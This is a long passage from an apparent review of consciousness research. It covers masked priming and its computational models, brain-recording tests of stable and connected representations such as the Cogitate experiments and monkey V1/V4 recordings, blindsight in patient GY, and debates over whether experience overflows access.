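Neumann and Scharlau (2007), in *Experiments on the Fehrer-Raab effect and the 'Weather Station Model'*, describe another explanation, that the hidden square might draw attention to its location, so that people become aware of the outer squares sooner and respond to those. At a delay of 75 milliseconds, however, people responded only about 85 milliseconds after the outer squares appeared. If they would normally take 160 milliseconds to detect those squares, attention would have to speed up their response by 75 milliseconds. An effect that large seems unlikely, but attention could still contribute.

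In the 2004 lecture, Mozer and colleagues also simulated Debner and Jacoby's test of whether people can deliberately avoid using a word. People see a masked word such as TABLE and then complete the stem TAB_ _, with instructions either to use the masked word if they can or to use any other word. In the simulation, a stable representation of TABLE enters working memory, which can then influence the completion toward or away from TABLE. A briefer representation still primes TABLE but never enters working memory, so the model has no record of which word to avoid. The test is a better measure of access than response speed alone because it examines whether people can use the information to follow an instruction.

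Debner and Jacoby's analysis suggested that conscious and unconscious perception depend on separate processes. The simulation uses the same perceptual pathway for both, and the word enters working memory only if its representation lasts.

### Whether masked priming can exceed visible priming

PIT predicts that masking never increases priming. Its learning rule uses the highest activity an output reaches during a trial. A masked stimulus and a visible one produce the same activity until the mask arrives. After that, the visible one can only match or raise that maximum.

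Marcel's experiment appears to contradict this prediction. Priming of the meaning that did not fit the context was −6 milliseconds without masking and 28 milliseconds with it. Masking also increased this priming in both attractor simulations, from 0.1 to 1.1 cycles in 1996 and from 5 to 12 cycles in 2004. The group's earlier models therefore contradicted a prediction that follows from its later model.

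The prediction covers Marcel's case, and his data contradict it if they are reliable. A defender of PIT could limit the prediction to the interpretation a person eventually reaches, since priming of the meaning that fitted the context was slightly stronger when the word was visible, at 42 milliseconds compared with 37. But PIT's learning rule makes no such exception. If the *hand* meaning of PALM reaches a probability of 0.4 and then falls as the *tree* meaning takes over, its maximum is 0.4 whether or not a mask arrives at the peak, so it gains equally in both cases.

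The attractor model in the 1996 paper avoids the contradiction because it divides a fixed amount of strengthening among all the attractors. The longer the network stays near the winning meaning, the smaller the share the other meaning receives. PIT does not divide its learning this way, but its prior probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the prior of the *tree* meaning lowers the priors of its rivals. This could have a similar effect by canceling the gain for the *hand* meaning.

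Colagrosso and Mozer's simulations left out these short-lived changes to the prior. In Marcel's experiment, the target appeared within about two seconds of the ambiguous word, so the changes could still have affected responses. If PIT included them, it could fit his results but would no longer predict that masked priming can never exceed visible priming.

The prediction would be safer if it covered only stimuli with one clear interpretation. But Marcel's result is weak evidence against the broader version, because Rohaut and colleagues did not find the masked priming that the contradiction depends on.

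### Whether the primes were really hidden

Greenwald and colleagues listed several reasons why unconscious priming had remained controversial: the effects were statistically weak, published replications were rare, and it was difficult to show that people had not consciously perceived the primes. Orchard's thesis illustrates the last difficulty. Orchard judged Marcel's procedure for setting the threshold of awareness unsatisfactory, and found no priming by meaning when the threshold was set using more trials. With other procedures, priming by word repetition was substantial, while priming by meaning was small but sometimes significant.

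Bar and Biederman's forced-choice result is less clear than "near chance" suggests. The 32 people failed to name about 554 of the 640 drawings in the first experimental block. If the trials were independent, their 28.5% accuracy on these drawings would be about 1.9 standard errors above chance, just short of the usual two-sided cut-off for significance. People always chose correctly after naming a drawing, so their accuracy over all the drawings was about 38%. The drawings were therefore not always invisible, and the claim of unconscious priming applies only to the trials on which naming failed.

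Even so, conscious recognition probably cannot explain most of the priming. If people knew the answer on some of those trials and guessed among four names on the rest, a score of 28.5% would mean they knew it about 5% of the time. They later named about 24% of the drawings they had missed. Bar and Biederman also found that later naming was unrelated to whether people had made the correct forced choice. But neither result excludes partial awareness, since someone who noticed only a long handle might still choose the wrong tool.

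Abrams and Greenwald tested awareness by asking people to classify masked versions of the practised words, with no time limit. They did not test the fragment primes, because a nonword like HULIP has no correct classification and TUMOR could be scored either by its own meaning or by the meanings of its fragments. The substitute is reasonable, since someone who recognised the fragments should have been able to use them to classify the words they came from, but it tests only indirectly whether people saw the fragments.

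The researchers then plotted each person's priming against their d′ on the awareness test and estimated the priming at a d′ of zero. The estimates were 0.326 for primes like HULIP and 0.230 for primes like TUMOR, both significantly above zero. Noise in the measurement of awareness can inflate such estimates by making the fitted line too flat. Suppose priming is really 0.3 × d′, so that it disappears without awareness, and the average d′ is 0.5. If noise halves the slope, the line will show a priming effect of 0.075 at a d′ of zero. Abrams and Greenwald replied that this problem requires an average d′ well above zero, a positive slope and substantial measurement error, and that none of their data sets had all three.

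Selecting participants after the fact creates a similar error. Suppose everyone can identify a masked word correctly 60% of the time on a two-choice test. With only 20 trials, about a quarter will score 50% or lower by chance. An experimenter who kept only those people would appear to have a group without awareness, although their true accuracy was 60%. A separate awareness test after selection would reveal the mistake.

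Abrams and Greenwald's regression avoids this kind of selection because it does not require discarding people who score above chance. Bar and Biederman replaced five people because they named fewer than 5% of the drawings in both experimental blocks. Keeping them would have made the effects smaller without changing the pattern. Selecting trials on which naming failed is a more serious concern because it removes the trials with the clearest evidence and so lowers the forced-choice score.

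The response-hand effect that Rohaut and colleagues found has a related weakness, since they noticed it only when analysing the results. They tested it again with 16 people who used both key arrangements. Brain recordings showed a brief difference when people answered "word" with the right hand, but the masked word had no significant effect on response times. People in this experiment could also distinguish masked words from nonwords slightly better than chance (d′ = 0.18).

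Ghio, Cassone and Tettamanti (2025), in *Unaware processing of words activates experience-derived information in conceptual-semantic brain networks*, hid words with continuous flash suppression instead of masking. In this method, changing patterns shown to one eye suppress awareness of what the other eye sees. The study used brain imaging to look for information about the meanings of hidden words for objects and emotions. According to the paper's title, such words activate information learned from experience. This supports the idea that word meaning can be processed without awareness, but brain activity alone doesn't show that the information can influence a response, or that brief masked words are processed in the same way.

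The evidence for masked priming is therefore stronger with repeated pictures and practised words than with the meanings of unpractised words. This fits Colagrosso and Mozer's theory, which requires that a stimulus leave some trace in a perceptual pathway but not that people understand whole words unconsciously.

### How much the fitted models show

Colagrosso and Mozer fitted six values to the picture-naming data. The similarity between the same shape in different positions was 0.95, and the strengths of valid associations were 22 in the perceptual pathway and 18 in the response pathway. The other three values were the diffusion constants of the two pathways and the step size for learning. They also set the similarity between different shapes to zero, which largely ensures that one chair does not prime another in the model. The human results amount to an initial naming rate, a gain for an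 identical drawing, a smaller gain for a moved one and almost no gain for a different one. Because Colagrosso and Mozer could adjust so many values, a good fit to these few results is only modest evidence for the model.

The forced-choice results required another adjustable value, which set how faithfully naming and choice reflected the output of the response pathway. At 0.72, the model scored 26.1%. Colagrosso and Mozer report that scores stayed near chance over a range of values, so the near-chance result did not depend on one precise setting. The below-chance score on the second presentation is somewhat better evidence than the naming rates, because the model reproduced a less obvious feature of the data.

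Colagrosso and Mozer argue that simply showing that a mechanism can produce the results is useful in a field with few working models. Their simulations show this for priming without naming. But a model with the same learning rule and some other limit on naming, such as a fixed threshold of activity, might fit the results equally well.

The simulations do not test the connection condition. If the effect of the response hand proved reliable, it might be relevant to that condition, because the same masked word would influence responses under one arrangement of the keys but not the other. However, Rohaut and colleagues also suggest that the choice of hand could change people's strategy, which would alter how they processed the word.

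A stricter test would be to fit the model to one set of exposure times and then predict naming and priming at others without changing any parameter values. PIT implies that priming should grow steadily with exposure even while people can name almost none of the pictures. To test the connection condition as well, the experimenter would have to keep the picture and mask the same and change only the response pathway the task requires.

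## Stability and long-range connection measured in the brain

If Colagrosso and Mozer's criterion is right, a stimulus's representation in the brain should be more stable or last longer when people report the stimulus than when they miss it, and more of the signal should reach the areas that control responses. Researchers have looked for both differences, mostly with stimuli so faint or brief that people see them only some of the time.

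### Reproducible patterns and stable ones

Schurger, Pereira and colleagues (2010), in *Reproducibility Distinguishes Conscious from Nonconscious Neural Representations*, scanned 12 people while they looked at simple line drawings of faces and houses. Each drawing used two colours of equal brightness. People saw the drawing when both eyes received the same version, but when the colours were swapped in one eye, the colours fused and people saw only a yellowish flickering square. On each trial, people chose between "face" and "house" and placed a high or low bet on their answer.

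With visible drawings, people were nearly always right and always bet high. With invisible ones, they were right 54% of the time, which was not significantly above chance, and their bets did not differ between right and wrong answers. A classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns into categories, could still distinguish faces from houses using activity in the temporal lobes, with 63% accuracy for visible drawings and 58% for invisible ones. Information about the invisible drawings had therefore reached these areas, although people could hardly use it.

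To measure reproducibility, the researchers treated the activity in a set of voxels, the small blocks of tissue that make up a scan, as a vector with one dimension per voxel. The vector's length gives the overall strength of the activity and its direction gives the relative pattern. The angle θ between two patterns u and v follows from

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

With two voxels, the patterns (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so the angle between them is 0 even though the second is twice as strong. The patterns (3, 4) and (4, 3) are equally strong, but their directions differ by about 16 degrees.

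The angle varied less from trial to trial when the drawings were visible. The length did not differ, so a stronger signal cannot explain the result. But the difference in angle appeared only in the voxels that carried information about invisible drawings. In the voxels that best distinguished visible faces from visible houses, visibility did not affect reproducibility. This fits poorly with the criterion, which concerns the representation people used for their answers. The visible and invisible displays also differed in their colours, which may account for some of the effect.

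Reproducibility also differs from stability, as Biyu He (2018) explains in *Robust, Transient Neural Dynamics during Conscious Perception*. Neural activity is reproducible if it follows the same course on every trial, and stable if it changes little within a trial. Either property can occur without the other. For example, a tune that sounds the same at every performance is reproducible but not stable, because its notes change as it is played. Mathis and Mozer's measure concerns stability, because it adds up how little a state moves during one trial.

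### Evidence that activity settles and evidence that it keeps changing

Schurger, Sarigiannidis and colleagues (2015), in *Cortical activity is more stable when sensory stimuli are consciously perceived*, measured how much brain activity changed within a trial. They recorded the brain's magnetic and electrical activity from outside the head (MEG and EEG) while people watched for stimuli at the threshold of visibility. Activity patterns were more stable when people reported seeing the stimulus, and stability alone was enough to classify single trials as seen or unseen. Differences in signal strength could not explain this. Schurger and colleagues also measured stability in EEG from patients with disorders of consciousness as they heard sounds, and it varied with their diagnosed level of consciousness.

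This is good evidence for the stability prediction, but a study from the same group suggests the opposite. In *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, Salti and colleagues (2015) compared seen and unseen trials. According to Biyu He, they trained classifiers to identify a stimulus's location from MEG recordings. A classifier trained at one moment worked better at other moments when people had not seen the stimulus, so the pattern that carried the location seemed to change more over time when people had seen the stimulus.

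Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017), in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, found both effects in the same recordings. They showed 11 people a faint striped patch, tilted left or right, for 33 to 67 milliseconds. The participants reported seeing it on 49% of trials. They identified the tilt correctly on 97% of those trials, and on 62% of the trials in which they denied seeing it.

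Slow activity, below 5 cycles per second, changed much faster on seen trials. Its rate of change peaked about 400 milliseconds after the patch appeared and returned to its earlier level after about a second. It also followed a more consistent path. The volume of possible patterns that the trials occupied shrank by 48% when people saw the patch and judged it correctly, compared with 18% when they missed it but guessed correctly. Faster rhythms, between 5 and 30 cycles per second, became more stable on seen trials. But slow activity distinguished seen from unseen trials much better, with 80% accuracy at 700 milliseconds.

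Biyu He suggests that the two 2015 studies disagree because measures of change over time mostly reflect fast activity, while classifiers mostly reflect slow activity. On this account, seeing a stimulus triggers a rapid sequence of brain activity patterns that is much the same each time.

A rapid sequence is compatible with the sufficiency condition, which requires only that each representation last long enough to affect the next pathway. MEG sensors pick up activity from many areas at once, so the pattern across the whole head can keep changing even if each area is stable in turn. For example, a visual area might hold the tilt steady for 100 milliseconds, then a decision area might represent the answer, and then a memory area might store it. A better test would follow information about the tilt within one area. Baria and colleagues could read the tilt from slow activity only briefly, and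 only on seen trials. This fits a requirement for a clear representation better than a requirement for a long-lasting one.

Information can also last without being accessible. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* (2017), people guessed the location of a target they had not seen with above-chance accuracy, even after several seconds. Unseen targets were not accompanied by the sustained activity found for seen targets. The paper's simulations show how slowly decaying changes in the connections between neurons could preserve the location while the neurons were quiet. Such a trace would not meet the sufficiency condition until something reactivated it. King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016), in *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information*, found that high-level cortex can also partly maintain unseen stimuli.

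*Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a pair of slightly offset lines appears for 30 milliseconds, a pair with the opposite offset follows for another 30, and people see only one combined pair. A magnetic pulse to the brain as late as 360 milliseconds after the first pair appears can still shift what they see towards one of the original pairs. The brain must therefore have kept some information about the separate pairs for most of that time, although people could not report them separately.

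### Where monkeys' brains lose a faint signal

Testing the connection condition requires following a signal from one brain area to another. In *The threshold for conscious report*, Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018) did this in monkeys. They recorded from V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), V4 (a later visual area) and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

On half the trials, a faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds. After a 450-millisecond delay, the monkey looked at where the circle had been or, if it had detected nothing, at a grey dot. The researchers called a circle easy if its contrast was above the level that the monkeys detected 80% of the time, and difficult if it was below the level they detected 40% of the time. They compared detected and missed circles of the same contrast.

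When the monkeys missed a difficult circle, activity was 46% of its level on detected trials in V1 and 14% in V4, so much of the signal was lost before it reached V1 and more was lost between V1 and V4. When they missed a circle of intermediate contrast, activity was 62% of its level on detected trials in V4 and 33% in the prefrontal cortex. For missed easy circles, these figures were 83% and 22%. The monkeys could therefore miss a circle because its signal was lost at any of several stages, and signals from brighter circles tended to get further.

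V1 and V4 responded at least as strongly to easy circles that the monkeys missed as to difficult ones that they detected. This is the most useful comparison for the criterion, because a signal in visual cortex failed to produce a response when one no stronger succeeded. The connection condition would predict this if transmission varies between trials. But the recordings measured how strongly groups of neurons fired, not how clearly they specified the circle's location, so the missed circles might still have been represented more poorly.

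The researchers also bypassed the eye by stimulating V1 with five electrical pulses, which made the monkeys see a spot of light. At every current strength, V4 responded more on trials when the monkeys detected the spot. With the weakest currents, V4 activity on missed trials was 16% of its level on detected trials, and with the strongest it was 83%. These results are better evidence that transmission itself varies, because the experimenters controlled the input to V1.

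Some of the variation existed before the circle appeared. The researchers combined measures such as pupil size, brain rhythms and the time the monkey took to start a trial, and predicted detections and misses with nearly 60% accuracy. One combination of measures predicted false alarms and was associated with higher firing in all three areas before the circle appeared. Another predicted detections but had little relation to false alarms, and was associated with stronger responses to the circle, especially in the higher areas. The first pattern resembles the effect of a lower cut-off for answering "yes", while the second resembles the effect of a better connection between the areas.

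Van Vugt and colleagues explain detection as ignition, the self-sustaining activity that workspace theory requires. But the prefrontal neurons they recorded help to plan eye movements, and the monkeys could report the circle only by moving their eyes. The prefrontal activity may therefore have been an early part of the response. The experiment also tested only one response, so it cannot show whether a detected circle was available for arbitrary responses.

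The route between the frontal cortex and the primary visual cortex (V1) may matter as much as the frontal cortex. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* (2024) analyses recordings from mice in two detection tasks and models a late wave of V1 activity that accompanies reports. In the model, the prefrontal cortex could produce this wave only through the parietal cortex.

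Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten patients who were shown briefly flashed words (*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*). Masked words produced activity in many areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds, but no coherent activity between distant areas. Visible words produced more long-distance synchrony. However, the mask differed between the two conditions. Synchronous activity also need not carry information about the word, as Kanai's analysis of anaesthetised macaques illustrates.

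### The Cogitate experiments

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of workspace theory so far, which the Cogitate Consortium ran using only pictures that people could see clearly. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and the criteria for failure before researchers with no stake in either theory collected the data. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex, while workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex.

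The 256 participants comprised 120 people in an MRI scanner, 102 whose activity the researchers recorded with MEG, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes in or on the brain. They saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, facing left, right or forwards. In each block, they looked out for two particular targets, such as one face and one object, so the other faces and objects were relevant to the task and the letters and shapes were not. The results for workspace theory were mixed:

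| Prediction for the prefrontal cortex | Result |
|---|---|
| It carries information about a picture's category | Yes, briefly |
| It carries information about orientation | Not in scans or electrode recordings; slightly above chance in MEG |
| It carries information about identity | No |
| It responds when a picture appears and again when it disappears | When it appears, but not when it disappears |
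| It briefly synchronises with areas selective for the category | Not on the measure agreed in advance for electrode recordings; yes on another measure |

In the electrode recordings, a classifier could use prefrontal activity to distinguish faces from objects with about 70% accuracy for roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The researchers trained it on trials when these categories were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials when they were relevant, so the result did not depend on one task. Activity towards the back of the cortex gave more than 95% accuracy for about as long as the picture stayed on the screen.

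Workspace theory's most serious failed prediction was that a second ignition would update the workspace when a picture disappeared, since the person's experience then changes to a blank screen. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted response both when it appeared and when it disappeared. The method was sensitive enough to find this pattern at ten electrodes in visual cortex. An exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with a similar pattern, but its responses came earlier than predicted.

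A second problem is that, in the electrode recordings, the researchers could not identify which way a face pointed from prefrontal activity. They could do so about 95% of the time from activity at the back of the cortex, after averaging small groups of trials. Prefrontal MEG activity gave 35% accuracy, against a chance level of 33%, but this might reflect a signal that had spread from areas further back. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some kinds of content, such as categories. However, they had no recordings from single neurons, so they could have missed a finer code.

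Integrated information theory also failed an important test, because the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony it predicts within the back of the cortex. In an analysis of how long activity kept the same pattern, information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, even when the face stayed visible for a second and a half. People could presumably still have reported the orientation. If so, either the brain can use a representation that keeps changing its form, or the method missed a stable one.

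### Experiments without a report

Frontal activity on reported trials may come from making the report. Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that some processing after perception happens only, or more strongly, when people see the stimulus, so comparing seen and unseen trials can exaggerate how much brain activity perception requires.

Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, review 37 papers based on recordings inside the human brain. They describe three ways to infer what people saw without asking:

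- People do a demanding task and fail to notice a second stimulus, then see it once the experimenter has told them about it.
- Involuntary eye movements reveal which of two competing images a person is seeing.
- The experimenter varies the strength of a stimulus and assumes that people see stronger ones more often.

An experiment that shares some authors with the review used the last method with 29 patients, who were shown faint faces. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish seen from unseen faces, using brain activity from trials in which patients pressed a button at once. These classifiers also worked in every region studied when patients delayed their answers. When patients only watched, the classifiers could distinguish stronger from weaker faces in the ventral visual cortex, which helps to recognise objects, but not in the parietal or frontal cortex.

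This suggests that much of the frontal and parietal signal came from the task, but the test could easily have missed a modest frontal signal. Suppose patients saw 70% of the stronger faces and 30% of the weaker ones. A classifier that could tell whether a face was seen with 60% accuracy would then tell whether it was stronger or weaker with only 54% accuracy.

Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, recorded from single neurons in macaques whose perception switched between images while the display stayed the same. The animals did not have to report what they saw. The activity of prefrontal neurons followed the switches, and the researchers could identify the current percept from the neurons' combined activity on single trials. In control experiments, they could still identify the stimulus when the animals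 suppressed the eye movements used to infer perception. *Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content* (2018) describes an earlier experiment without reports in which 60–90% of the prefrontal neurons selective for a stimulus followed its visibility.

The difference may come from the method, since a large electrode averages over many neurons that may prefer different images. Stockart and colleagues also warn that laboratory monkeys are trained for a long time with rewards, which could affect their responses. Delaying the report is a compromise, because people cannot yet prepare a particular movement but can still decide whether a pattern was there. In one experiment that Stockart and colleagues review, people had to wait 650 milliseconds before they could prepare an answer, and the prefrontal cortex still responded more strongly to patterns they saw.

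*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) says the hope behind these experiments is to find the activity behind experience by removing the effects of report. The experiments can also help separate access from the use of information, because people who watch in silence still have access. Activity that disappears without a report is probably part of using the information, while activity that remains may be part of what makes it available.

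### Testing the criterion and locating it in the brain

The criterion doesn't name a brain area, so most of the Cogitate results concern only where or how the brain satisfies it. If people could have said which way a face was pointing, its orientation was accessible even though the prefrontal recordings carried little or no information about it. This counts against a workspace that copies every detail into the prefrontal cortex, but it is compatible with van der Velde's account, in which the representation stays where it is and the workspace only opens a path to it. The absence of ignition when a picture disappears is also a problem for workspace theory, but the criterion doesn't require ignition.

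Comparisons between seen and unseen trials bear directly on the sufficiency condition. They support a clear, repeatable representation more strongly than one that stays constant over time. Of this evidence, the monkey recordings best support the connection condition because they track the same signal on both sides of a connection.

None of these experiments tests whether a reported stimulus is available for arbitrary responses. To test this, an experimenter could show the same faint stimulus on every trial and reveal only afterwards whether to answer with an eye movement, a key press or a choice from memory. If the criterion is right, participants should be able to make whichever response is requested on trials where a clear signal gets through. Blocking the route to one response system should impair that response and leave the others intact.

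Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a further test of the two theories in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Animal recordings could provide the single-neuron detail that the Cogitate experiments lacked, but a test of the criterion would also have to vary the response.

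## Blindsight, unreported experience and other disputed cases

In blindsight, people guess correctly about things they deny seeing. It is a good case for working out what the two-condition criterion includes and excludes, because researchers have given a few patients many different tasks.

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips reviews the evidence on GY, the most studied blindsight patient. GY lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex after an accident at age eight. When researchers later flashed bright spots in the right half of his visual field, he reported seeing nothing at almost every location. But he could tell facial expressions apart when he had to choose between given answers. Accuracy in blindsight can be close to 100% for the direction of a moving stimulus.

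### Which condition fails in blindsight

The sufficiency condition is the more obvious candidate, because Farah observed in 1994 that vision without reported awareness always turns out to be degraded. A poor representation may be good enough to choose between an X and an O but not to name an object. Similarly, a rough output in Mozer and colleagues' simulations could separate two responses but not 200.

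Poor quality does not explain everything, however, because on Persaud and Cowey's evidence the connection condition fails too. They showed GY a striped patch in either the upper or the lower part of his blind field. At high contrast, he chose the correct location 64% of the time when asked where the patch was. When asked where it was not, he still chose the patch's location 62% of the time. A signal that gives 64% accuracy on the first question could give the same accuracy on the second, so he should have chosen the patch's location only 36% of the time. We would expect this result if the representation could guide one response but GY could not redirect it to suit a new instruction.

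### Degraded vision and cautious answers

Phillips argues that people with blindsight have conscious vision in the blind field, but that it is so poor and so unlike normal sight that they set a very strict cut-off for saying they see something.

For example, a patient with a d′ of 1.5 and a cut-off 3 standard deviations above the average for blank trials would report only about 7% of the stimuli, but could correctly say which of two intervals contained a stimulus about 86% of the time.

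The same idea could explain GY's errors with the striped patch. When asked where the patch was not, he may have chosen the location with the stronger signal by default, and switched to the other location only if he judged that he saw the patch. If his cut-off for that judgement was strict, he would rarely switch, so his answers would be almost the same as when he was asked where the patch was.

Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY used a much stricter cut-off when answering "yes" or "no" than when choosing between intervals. For moving stimuli, this accounted for the whole difference in performance between the tasks. For stationary stimuli, GY was more sensitive when choosing between intervals, even after a standard correction for how the tasks differ. That might mean GY chose using information that was unavailable for a "yes" or "no" answer.

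Phillips prefers another explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey proposed, in which GY's cut-off moved from trial to trial. A moving cut-off makes sensitivity look lower than it is. If the cut-off varied with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 2 would appear to be about 1.4. This wouldn't affect choices between intervals, because they don't depend on a cut-off.

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply that awareness in blindsight is impaired relative to visual sensitivity, even if it is not abolished. As Phillips explains in a later commentary, *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, the disagreement is partly about whether the cut-off is part of perception, which would make signals below it unconscious, or only governs what people are willing to say, in which case they may experience signals that they don't report.

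A separate question for access is whether GY could use the signal for other purposes if he trusted it. An experimenter could ask him to guess silently where the patch was and then point to the other location. If he pointed to the patch only 36% of the time, his earlier errors probably came from his strategy rather than a missing connection.

### A person who prompts their own guesses

Block imagined a blindsight patient who had learned to guess without being asked. Information about the blind field would come to mind, as the time of day sometimes does. This "super-blindsighter" would know there was a horizontal line in the blind field and could mention it or reason from it, but would say that knowing this was nothing like seeing a line. Block presented the case as an example of access without experience.

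Block specified that the accessed state is the visual representation, not the thought it causes. The two-condition criterion does not clearly settle which of the two is accessed. If the visual representation can drive speech, pointing and memory, it is accessed. But it may drive only the process that produces the thought, which then drives the other responses. The visual representation would then have a single response pathway, and only the thought would be accessed. The criterion would need a rule about indirect connections to tell these cases apart. Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, discusses a stricter standard that requires content to be usable without any further processing.

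In *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further*, Kauffmann (2004) denies that the super-blindsighter has access without experience and proposes excluding "weak dispositional states" from access consciousness.

No real patient clearly fits Block's description. A monkey called Helen, which had lost nearly all of its visual cortex, sometimes behaved as if it could see without prompting, but the remaining cortex may have given it some ordinary sight. The blindsight patient GY sometimes knows that a stimulus is there while claiming to see nothing, but he also seems to have some kind of sensation. Block's hypothetical case therefore shows at most that his definition allows access without experience, not that such access occurs.

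### Unconscious working memory and control

Colagrosso and Mozer list working memory as one of the response pathways, so evidence that unseen stimuli can enter it would matter for the criterion. In the experiment on working memory without sustained activity, people guessed the location of an unseen target better than chance after several seconds. The information therefore lasted, but it reached only one kind of response.

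Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, define working memory as the ability to hold information briefly and manipulate it for a current task. They conclude from a review of visual studies that the evidence does not support an unconscious working memory store, but they see independent reasons to think working memory may operate on information that people perceived unconsciously.

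Occasional glimpses could also produce a result like this. Suppose a target can appear in any of 20 locations, and people glimpse it on 10% of the trials they call "unseen". If they guess at random on the rest, they will be right on 14.5% of the "unseen" trials, almost three times the chance level of 5%.

Similar evidence exists for control processes, such as those that stop a movement. In 2008, Simon van Gaal and colleagues published an experiment in which people responded to one signal but had to withhold the response if another signal came first. A stop signal hidden by a mask still slowed their responses slightly, so it reached a process that restrains action. But the participants already knew what the signal meant, and slowing down is a single response, so the result does not show that they could have named the signal, remembered it or used it under a different rule.

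A better test would vary what people have to do with a hidden stimulus. For example, they could hold a hidden pattern in mind and learn only after a delay whether to rotate it, compare it with another or describe it. If they could do all of these, the pattern would be accessed even if they denied seeing it, and they would resemble Block's super-blindsighter. The delayed guesses and slower responses don't show nearly this much flexibility.

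### More letters than a person can report

Experience without access is harder to demonstrate, because people normally have to access an experience to report it. Block's main evidence comes from Sperling's experiment, in which people could name only about four letters from an array, but could name the letters in almost any row that a later tone indicated. Block takes seriously their reports of seeing all or almost all of the letters. If they experienced nearly the whole array but only about four letters reached working memory, their experience exceeded access. Philosophers call this claim "overflow".

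The claim that experience overflows access depends on which of Block's two senses of access is meant. Broad access includes information that attention could bring into the workspace, while narrow access excludes it. According to *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness*, Block links experience to broad access and access consciousness to narrow access. In the broad sense, all the letters were accessible, so there was no overflow.

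The two-condition criterion applies to one representation at a time. Any one of the letters could have driven a response if the tone had picked out its row, although no one could have reported all of them. Almost every letter was accessed if a connection that opens in time is enough for access, but perhaps only four were if the connection must already exist.

Victor Lamme's group in Amsterdam found a similar effect at longer delays. People saw an array of rectangles, then a blank screen, then a second array, and had to say whether a particular rectangle had changed orientation. In the version Phillips describes in the 2018 paper, people retained about ten rectangles if a line pointed to the relevant one during the blank interval, but just under six if the line came only after the second array had appeared.

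These experiments show that people retain more than they can report at once. Stazicker (2018), in *Partial report is the wrong paradigm*, argues that they cannot show whether people experience the rest. Suppose one theory holds that people experience everything that the visual system retains in detail, and another that they experience only what they access. Both can accept the same account of what the visual system retains and what reaches working memory, so both predict the same answers. By Bayes' theorem,

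odds after the experiment = odds before it × (probability of the results if overflow occurs / probability of the results if it doesn't)

The last term is 1, so the results leave the odds unchanged.

Bronfman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by showing people coloured letters in four rows of six. A cue before the array directed attention to one row, and people later had to name a letter from it. They also judged whether the colours in a row were varied or similar. Their colour judgements were right 69% of the time for the cued row and 66% for the others, even though remembering letters from the cued row should have occupied working memory. In a separate test with masks, accuracy was 47% when people said they had not seen the colours and 84% when they said they had seen them well.

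Bronfman and colleagues reasoned that nobody could judge the variety of the colours without representing each one, so people must have experienced colours that they did not access. Stazicker replies that people may have experienced only the overall variety, which they did access, while the individual colours remained unconscious. If so, each colour might have reached only the process that estimates variety, and the estimate could then drive many responses.

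When Ward and colleagues rearranged the colours in the uncued rows without changing their variety, people didn't notice the change but judged the variety just as well. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that experience is sparse. Phillips points out that both sides agree that the individual colours did not enter working memory, and this alone would explain why people missed the change.

Block also finds it hard to accept that someone could experience a shape as an oblong without experiencing whether it was upright or on its side. Stazicker answers that any support for Block's view must come from introspection, since the experiments measure only what people can report. In *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer ask how often people make the underlying claim to have seen every letter.

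### Whether the uncued letters are clearly represented

Both sides usually assume that the visual system represents nearly all the letters clearly before the tone sounds. In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), for example, Cohen and Dennett propose that the brain stores the letters' identities unconsciously until the tone directs attention to them.

Gross and Flombaum, in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?*, question this assumption. The signal from the eye is noisy, and the visual system has to infer which letters most probably caused it. Sperling used 20 different letters, so there are 400 possible pairs but about 4,000 trillion possible arrays of 12. The visual system may therefore work on one region at a time. Without a tone, it might start near the centre of the array and get three to five letters right, whereas a tone could lead it to start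 with the indicated row. On this account, the tone changes which letters become clear, so no large store of letters is necessary.

A sound can change how people see something that has already happened. When two discs move towards each other and meet, they usually seem to pass through one another. A sound up to 150 milliseconds after they meet can make them seem to bounce.

The number of possible arrays matters less if the visual system can recognise each letter separately, because it then has only 20 possibilities at each of 12 positions. The argument therefore depends on how much neighbouring letters affect one another's recognition. It is also harder to apply to the Amsterdam experiments, where the cue can come up to four seconds after the first array. Gross and Flombaum respond to those experiments by questioning whether working memory holds a fixed number of items. Gross argues in *Perceptual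 Consciousness and Cognitive Access from the Perspective of Capacity-Unlimited Working Memory* that the case for overflow from delayed cues fails without that assumption.

| View | Are letters outside the reported set clearly represented before the tone? | Do people experience them individually? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen and Dennett | Yes | No |
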